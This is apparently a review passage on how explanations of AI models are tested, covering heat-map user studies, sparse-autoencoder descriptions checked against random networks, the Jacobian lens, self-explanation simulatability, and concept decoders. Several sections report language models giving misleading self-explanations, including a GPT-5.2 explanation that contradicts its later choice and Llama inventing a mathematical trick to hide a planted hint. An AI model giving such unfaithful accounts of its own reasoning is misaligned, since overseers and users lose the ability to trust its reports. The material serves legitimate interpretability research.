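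The positive results also call for some caution. The researchers found two significant effects in 20 comparisons, where they could expect about one by chance. The forward test also gave every student a second look at the examples, which may have helped regardless of the explanations.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving different people different kinds of explanation. They tested heat maps, which color the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a network. Participants studied five photographs with the network's outputs, either with or without heat maps, and then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without heat maps. They did this three times. Hiding the heat maps during the test matters because a heat map can give away the output without helping anyone understand it. The researchers measured the usefulness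 of an explanation as

usefulness = accuracy of people who trained with it / accuracy of people who trained without it

A score above 1 means the explanation helped. They recruited 1,150 people and tested six heat-map methods on three tasks.

In the first task, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. After the last round of training, people who had seen no heat maps correctly predicted 63 percent of its outputs, while those who had seen maps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84 percent. In the second, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. People correctly predicted 79 percent of its outputs without heat maps and 86 percent with maps from SmoothGrad. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods significantly helped people predict its outputs.

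The best method also varied by task. A method called Saliency gave no significant benefit with the huskies but was among the best with the leaves, while the reverse was true for Grad-CAM.

Researchers usually compare heat maps using a formal measure of faithfulness: they remove the most highlighted pixels and check how far the network's score falls. This measure didn't predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues also used the compressed file size of a heat map as a rough substitute for its Kolmogorov complexity. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but the result was inconclusive for the leaves.

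They suggest that the heat maps failed with the foxes because they show which part of an image a network uses, but not which features of that part it responds to. A bright patch over a fox's ears doesn't reveal whether the network responds to their width or to how pointed they are. For the huskies, knowing that the network used the background was nearly the whole explanation. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their suggestion. The suggestion is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, so it needs testing on more tasks.

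### Whether the explanations people like help them decide

The apartment experiments suggested that people who can predict a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly compared predicting a model with using it to make decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The system was right 75 percent of the time. It explained its judgments with either four similar meals with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

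In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62 percent of them preferred the system that showed similar meals.

In the decision experiment, another 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Those with no help were right 46 percent of the time. The system's recommendation raised this to 68 percent, and adding explanations raised it to 74 percent. This time, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists, and 65 percent trusted them more. But people were worse at catching the system's errors with the ingredient lists than with the similar meals. When the system was wrong, they answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the lists and 63 percent with the meals. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main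 results.

Ratings in the decision experiment favored the worse explanation, and predictions didn't distinguish between the two. This is a problem for judging explanations by prediction alone. However, this prediction test was weaker than Hase and Bansal's because participants could see the explanation while predicting, so they could work out the answer from it without learning how the system behaved in general.

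Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict what a system will do, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have glanced at the lists, assumed the system was competent, and read no further. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them pay closer attention to the explanations.

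Language models make this problem more pressing because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who already knew the answer to a problem were most accurate when they saw the model's solution without an explanation. Those who didn't know the answer were less likely to accept a wrong one when they were shown its strengths and weaknesses. One-sided explanations are easier to agree with but give readers less to check.

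In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers that a language model wrote from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants didn't always trust it more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled experiments and finds that explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI make together. Citations can also increase trust even when the source only weakly supports the answer, although access to sources may help people spot wrong answers.

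Not every recent result fits this pattern. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people looking for health information and found that a mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on their trust in language models or their confidence in deciding whether to rely on them. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent, so the extra confidence seems to have been largely justified. But the study is too small to show how often this would happen elsewhere, and an explanation that helps when the model is right may still mislead people when it is wrong.

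### Why preference still matters

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they found them too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed all the evidence for and against a conclusion. Even if the short rules were easier to apply, they wouldn't help a hospital whose doctors refused to use them. Colin and colleagues also take the user into account, and expect the most useful explanations to leave some things out so that people can follow them.

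There is a good case for asking people which explanations they prefer, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend this alongside measures of performance. But a high rating isn't evidence that people have read an explanation. If the researchers' account of mental effort is right, some participants preferred the ingredient lists but gave them little attention.

Researchers can measure this more directly by giving people a real decision, making the explanation optional, and recording whether they open it. Some of the model's outputs have to be wrong, because the two explanations in the meal experiment gave clearly different results only when the recommendation was wrong. If two explanations do equally well on a test like that, it makes sense to choose the one people like better.

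## Tests of descriptions in words and pictures against random networks

Researchers can test an explanation of what a neural network has learned by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and producing the explanation again. If the new explanation looks just as good, its quality must come from something other than what the network learned, such as the input or the explanation method.

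### Pictures that look right without any training

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early version of this test, examined heat maps of the kind that Colin and colleagues later gave to people in the husky experiment. The researchers randomized the weights of image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. With some methods, including Grad-CAM, the maps changed as the networks lost what they had learned. Guided Backpropagation kept producing sharp outlines of the object even after the upper layers were random. An edge detector, which involves no training, draws similar outlines. Someone who sees a bird outlined in such a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

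Geirhos and colleagues (2023) found a different problem with feature visualizations, which are pictures that a program generates to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They altered networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. Unaltered networks also processed the visualizations very differently from natural images, so a picture that strongly activates a unit may be a poor guide to what the unit normally responds to.

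Researchers have since applied random baselines to descriptions in words, which are now a common way to explain the parts of a language model.

### How a program describes part of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is a latent. If x is the original list, the autoencoder approximates it as

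x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here z₁ is how active the first latent is, and d₁ is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers as long as x. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the z values from x, and the other half, the decoder, stores the directions. A common training procedure adjusts both to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the few largest z values. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, an autoencoder might turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 latents.

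Nobody could describe that many latents by hand, so researchers automate the work. They run a lot of text through the network and collect the passages that activate each latent most strongly. A language model then reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.

To score the description, another language model, or a fresh copy of the same one, tries to predict from it when the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives instructions for three ways of doing this:

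- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how active the latent is on each text, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- **Detection:** the scorer says which texts activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.

In a fuzzing example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the description is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The scorer should accept a text with marks around "tight end" and reject another text, also about football, with marks around "about" and "men." *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that fuzzing is therefore stricter than detection. A typical test in that paper uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long.

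Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the measure used in the cancer-cell example. Here, the AUC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

### An invented scoring example

Suppose a latent responds only to the word "apartment," but its description says "words about housing." The texts and numbers below are invented.

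| Text | Actual activity | Predicted activity | Scorer expects activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apartment has two bathrooms | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| She rented an apartment in May | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Apartment prices fell again | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Their house has a large garden | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| The train was late | 0 | 0 | No |
| He ordered soup and bread | 0 | 0 | No |

The simulation score, the correlation between the two columns of numbers, is 0.71. For detection, there are nine ways to pair an active text with an inactive one. The scorer gets six pairs right and ties on the three that include the house, so the AUC is (6 + 1.5)/9, or 0.83.

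For fuzzing, suppose the scorer sees the first three texts twice. The first time, "apartment" is marked, and the second time, "bathrooms," "rented" and "again" are marked instead. The scorer accepts "apartment" every time, but also "bathrooms" and "rented," since both have to do with housing. It gets three pairs right and ties on six, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 3)/9, or 0.67. The description "the word 'apartment'" would get a perfect score on both tests.

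None of these scores depends on how the rest of the network uses the latent, so they would be the same even if it didn't use the latent at all.

Huang and colleagues (2023) had already tested an earlier set of descriptions, which GPT-4 had written for single neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores were often wrong about when a neuron was active. When the researchers changed the neurons' activity, they found little or no effect on how GPT-2 XL handled the concepts in the descriptions.

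### Trained networks, random networks and noise

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the whole procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. They took models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each, which differed in their weights and in their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network).

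| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except for embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random but fixed for each token |
| Untrained | Pythia's starting weights | Random but fixed for each token |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time a token appears |

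In the noise control, the word "apartment" enters the network as different numbers every time, so no latent can respond to it consistently. The researchers expected descriptions of this version to do no better than guessing.

They trained autoencoders at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

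In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results. In the researchers' published details of individual latents, sixteen from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, averaging about 0.85, and five from its noise control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

The result held when the researchers varied the autoencoders' size and used ten times as much training text. They also tried much smaller autoencoders on the billion-parameter model. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their descriptions scored about the same.

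The latents from random networks show how this can happen. One responded to "papers," whether the text was about abrasive papers, a car's documents or essays. Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A third responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes," "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Each pattern is clear but consists only of the same token recurring.

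A description can score high and still be wrong. One latent from the trained model scored 0.961 with a description about words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or return, but the published examples that activate it are names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreiger. A scorer might accept marks on "Kre" because it contains "re" and reject marks on unrelated tokens, so the test wouldn't expose the mistake.

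### Counting the tokens that activate a latent

Heap and colleagues had expected trained and random networks to have different kinds of latents, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. For the passages used to write a latent's description, they calculated the share of the latent's total activity that falls on each token. They used these shares to calculate the token entropy, which has the same form as Sinha and colleagues' measure of complexity for word highlights. It is zero for a latent that responds only to "papers" and rises as activity spreads over more tokens.

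Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained networks, so later latents depended less on single tokens, but it stayed low in the random networks. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to many unrelated tokens. Entropy therefore can't be used to identify a trained network without the description score.

The two measures work better together. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. For example, one latent in the twentieth layer of the largest model responded to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy was 0.639 and its description scored 0.900. A latent from the noise control had a similar entropy, 0.609, but its description scored 0.565.

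Heap and colleagues describe entropy as only an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is. A latent that responds to "flat," "apartment" and "condo" has higher entropy than one that responds only to "apartment," but it may just be responding to three words.

### Whether descriptions of random networks are wrong

The descriptions may be correct despite these results. A random network still transforms its input, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may faithfully capture this simple computation. If a latent responds to "papers," it is accurate to describe it that way.

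They also show why random weights needn't destroy the structure of the input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for many possible concepts and z is mostly zeros because only a few concepts are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are present in the result, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder can look for the new directions just as it could for the old ones. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, so the researchers tested small random networks with such steps. These networks seemed to preserve the structure, and in some tests their output looked sparser than their input. The researchers leave open whether this preservation or any increase in sparsity matters more in full-size language models.

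The results also depend on the network. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also cite a study of chess networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a meaningful concept. In chess, a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) depends on where several pieces stand, so a network can't recognize it from a single token.

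Heap and colleagues used one family of models and mainly one set of texts, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their results are a reason to distrust an average description score as evidence that a network has learned something, particularly for large language models. The entropy results suggest that trained networks do contain more, though the average score doesn't show it.

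### Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They made each list of 100 activations by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, with some directions appearing much more often than others.

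An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mostly the ones that appeared most often. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43 percent. Heap and colleagues used this type for most of their tests.

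The researchers then used detection to score 200 latents from each autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Each test had 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. Descriptions of latents from a fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. In another version, the decoder's directions started out random and had to stay close to their initial values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Descriptions of that version's latents averaged 0.88.

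This version could still learn a lot, so the result doesn't establish that learning the directions hardly matters. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. The description score also depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder could learn freely.

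In a harder test, the autoencoder kept its encoder frozen at random values and learned only the decoder and the activity thresholds. About 30 percent of the latents still scored above 0.7, so even a random direction in a trained network's activity can have a describable pattern. But full training gave clearly better results, so the score does reflect some of what the encoder learns.

Korznikov and colleagues got similarly close results on other standard tests. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves. Their baselines also test something different from Heap and colleagues'. Korznikov and colleagues used a fully trained language model in every case, so a describable latent could still reflect something the model had learned.

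### Descriptions that start from the output

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead look for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper and Anthropic's companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compare these patterns to people's conscious thoughts, but the experiments don't depend on that comparison.

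Their method is called the Jacobian lens. For a layer in the middle of the network, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in its activity would change the activity at the final layer, for the current token and every later one. They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. For the activity h at that layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

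W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activity into words, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens are the description, so no second language model has to write one. Averaging picks out words that the activity tends to produce in general, even if the model isn't about to say them.

For example, the researchers gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is." The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the text nor the answer. They swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

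On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, replacing the intermediate concept with another changed the answer to match 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A random network couldn't pass this test because it has no correct answer to change.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer, 8, in which case exchanging it would change the answer directly, and the model might not be reasoning about spiders at all. To check this, the researchers exchanged the answers instead. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

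The researchers also built a representation of each concept without using the lens, then divided it into the part the lens can describe and the part it can't. To compare the two parts, they swapped one at a time with the corresponding part of another concept's representation.

| Task | Share of the variation that the lens describes | Success when exchanging that part | Success when exchanging the rest |
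|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item, such as a sport | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with a hidden step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success on the first task means that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and on the second that the new answer was the most likely one. When the researchers also kept the remaining part from affecting the describable part later in the network, its success rate fell to zero on the first task and to 6 percent on the second.

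The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The second is more informative because the hidden step never appears in the output. In both cases, a small, describable part of the activity produced most of the effect.

The describable part isn't always enough to produce the expected answer. In another experiment, the researchers made the same kind of exchange in 16 sentence patterns, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak." The exchange worked in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its top words sometimes make no sense.

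Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from outside Anthropic. He finds the evidence for stored intermediate steps compelling but doubts some of the details. On some questions he looked at, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the timing check may not rule out the objection for every question or model. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, and thinks it will mainly help researchers form hypotheses.

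### What a high description score is evidence of

A high description score is direct evidence that someone with the description can predict when a latent is active. It is weaker evidence that training produced the latent if latents from a random network often score just as well. In an invented example, 80 of 100 latents score above 0.8 in a trained network and 75 of 100 do in a random one. A score that high is only about 1.07 times (80/75) as likely in the trained network, so it is almost no evidence of learning. But if 20 of the high-scoring trained latents respond to many different tokens and only one of the high-scoring random latents does, that combination is 20 times as likely in the trained network. The same score can therefore be strong evidence of learning for a latent that responds to many surnames but weak evidence for one that responds to a single word.

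A network may use what a description names in some tasks but not in others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a particular language, such as Spanish, with four different tasks. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text.

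A network can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked the model about the length of a line, and changing them altered its answer but not where it broke the lines. Someone relying on the lens could not have predicted the line breaks.

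## Tests of whether an explanation predicts or controls a language model

Knowing what one latent responds to rarely lets anyone predict what a language model will write. Researchers therefore also test whether explanations help predict the model's answers. Often a second language model makes the predictions, as students did in Hase and Bansal's experiments. It predicts each answer with and without the explanation, and the explanation's score is how much it improves the predictions.

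### A language model in place of the reader

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this method to test how well language models explain their own answers. For heart disease, the test works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same real data who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
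3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the answer about the first patient. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient.
4. The predictor does this again, now with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the question about the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the **normalized simulatability gain**:

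normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which gives a score of 34.7 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

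Dividing the improvement by the maximum possible improvement can change which model ranks higher. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro's explanations add slightly more points than Gemini 3 Flash's, but Pro's normalized gain is lower because its predictors had more room to improve.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
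| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The full study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business, income and moral dilemmas, and used five language models as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with normalized gains from 11 to 37 percent.

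The predictors were already right about 70 percent of the time without explanations, so the score counts only the improvement. That improvement depends on the predictor's ability as well as the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five, improved by 4.8 points, while Qwen 3 32B started much lower and improved by 11.9. A person's gain could differ from both. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which also tested people, reported positive results too.

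In one comparison, predictors did better with the Qwen 3 models' explanations for the user, which averaged 135 words, than with the chains of reasoning the models produced before each answer, which averaged 722. The shorter length may not be the reason, because the explanations, unlike the reasoning, answered a request to say what mattered.

### Explanations from a different model

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Predictors tended to expect the model to change its answer too often. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different answer 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation, and 12 to 20 percent with one. Any confident argument for the first answer might have produced some of this reduction in errors.

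Mayne and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their own answers reflect self-knowledge. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks.

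In the same figures, explanations from other models provided about 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Those explanations may still be accurate, because two models might both weigh chest pain heavily, for instance, and either one's explanation would then describe both. But a large gain alone is weak evidence that a model is reporting on its own workings.

### Explanations that mislead

In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would let the car continue.

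The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations met that definition, depending on the model. This may overstate the harm, since the predictors might have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanation. For predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This looks more like difficulty in describing a complicated judgment than an attempt to hide bias.

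The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6 percent for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions significantly worse. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), also found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and dataset.

Some prediction failures have nothing to do with the explanation, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness need to allow for this variation. Mayne and colleagues measured its effect by running two models repeatedly and calculating the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. The ideal predictor scored 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, while the models' explanations achieved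 35.6 and 34.9 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from something other than variation between runs.

The gain also shrinks as the second question becomes less like the first. The main results cover yes-or-no questions that differ in one or two features, and the researchers say extending the method to free text is an open problem. On questions about social stereotypes, which didn't come from tables of data, the normalized gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

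### Training a decoder to predict the model

Instead of asking a model to explain itself, researchers can train a second network to read its activations and predict what it will do. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. They designed the system so that people could inspect what passes from one network to the other:

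1. Llama reads 32 tokens of ordinary web text. The researchers record its activations at the last 16 tokens, as a list of 4,096 numbers for each.
2. An **encoder** scores each list against 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. A **decoder**, which is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, receives only these concepts. It has to predict the next 16 tokens of the text, one at a time.
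4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to improve the predictions.
5. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

If a is the list of activations for one token, the decoder receives

a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁ × a + b)

Here W₁ and b calculate the 32,768 scores, TopK keeps the 16 highest, and W₂ turns them back into a list that the decoder can take as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't pass on the answer and has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. A separate program writes a description of each concept, as is done for the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

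The researchers trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age, to check that it hadn't just memorized its training questions. With enough training, it did about as well as a decoder that could read all the activations. The decoder did poorly when the researchers replaced the encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so concepts that reconstruct activations well aren't necessarily the best ones for prediction.

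In another test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it hadn't memorized, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the question as a "top-secret shortcut." When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was more likely to mention the hint.

The decoder was also more likely than Llama to give a legal reason for refusing harmful requests. Llama usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But that description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active in many texts unrelated to law.

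Better evidence supports the decoder's account of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what Llama was thinking about besides numbers, it mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. The explanation makes sense because 9.11 comes after 9.9 when both are read as dates, and the intervention supports it independently of the decoder.

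### Concepts that only a machine can use

The decoder may get information from concepts that people wouldn't understand. In one example, Llama had been told that its user had male-pattern genetic predispositions, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. Huang and colleagues list the concepts relevant to the user's gender, which include one for the name "Luis" and another for "Jeff," though neither name appears in the conversation. A person might infer from these concepts that the user is a man, or might conclude that the user is called Luis.

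Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training makes the concepts readable to the decoder, which is a very rough substitute for a person. The concepts' description scores improved with more training, but only slightly after about 100 million tokens. A person may also have a lot to read, since 16 concepts for each of 16 tokens make up to 256 entries.

The short list can leave out information too. The researchers tricked Llama into giving harmful instructions and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. For one of the tricks, the decoder recognized the harmful request more than three times as often when it read the activations directly instead of the list of concepts. Better prediction may therefore mean giving up an explanation that people can inspect.

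In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. The oracle is easy to question, but its answers are hard to check because it doesn't show how it reached them.

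A decoder or oracle might also succeed by reconstructing the text that the model read and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion. This could explain part of the result with the secret hints, since a decoder that recovers the user's message also recovers the shortcut in it.

Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this by asking about facts that weren't in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favorite food. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, so reconstructing it isn't enough. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent before training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The oracles had never been trained on activations from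 models trained on these biographies.

These results show that oracles can read some information that isn't in the prompt but are often wrong. They usually give an answer even when they have little basis for it, and they aren't trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still cites text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes changes to their training data and method.

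### Whether well-described latents can control the output

If a description correctly says what a latent does, increasing the latent's activity should push the model's answers toward the description. Researchers call this steering. For example, increasing a latent for "cake" should make the model write about cake. If x is the list of activations and v is the latent's direction, steering replaces x with

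x + αmv

where m sets a scale, such as the latent's highest normal activity, and α is the strength that the researchers choose.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared description scores with steering scores for 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. An answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0 overall, so a model can't do well by only repeating a concept word such as "cake". The researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

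Kendall's tau measures how well the two scores agree across all 4,005 possible pairs of autoencoders. A pair counts as 1 if the autoencoder with better descriptions also steers better and −1 if it doesn't, and tau is the average. It was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with better descriptions also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

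The link was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, with a tau of 0.54 for those with about 50 latents active at a time. For those with about 520, tau was −0.22, although that could be due to chance. A weak overall link isn't surprising, since description scores don't depend on how a latent affects the output.

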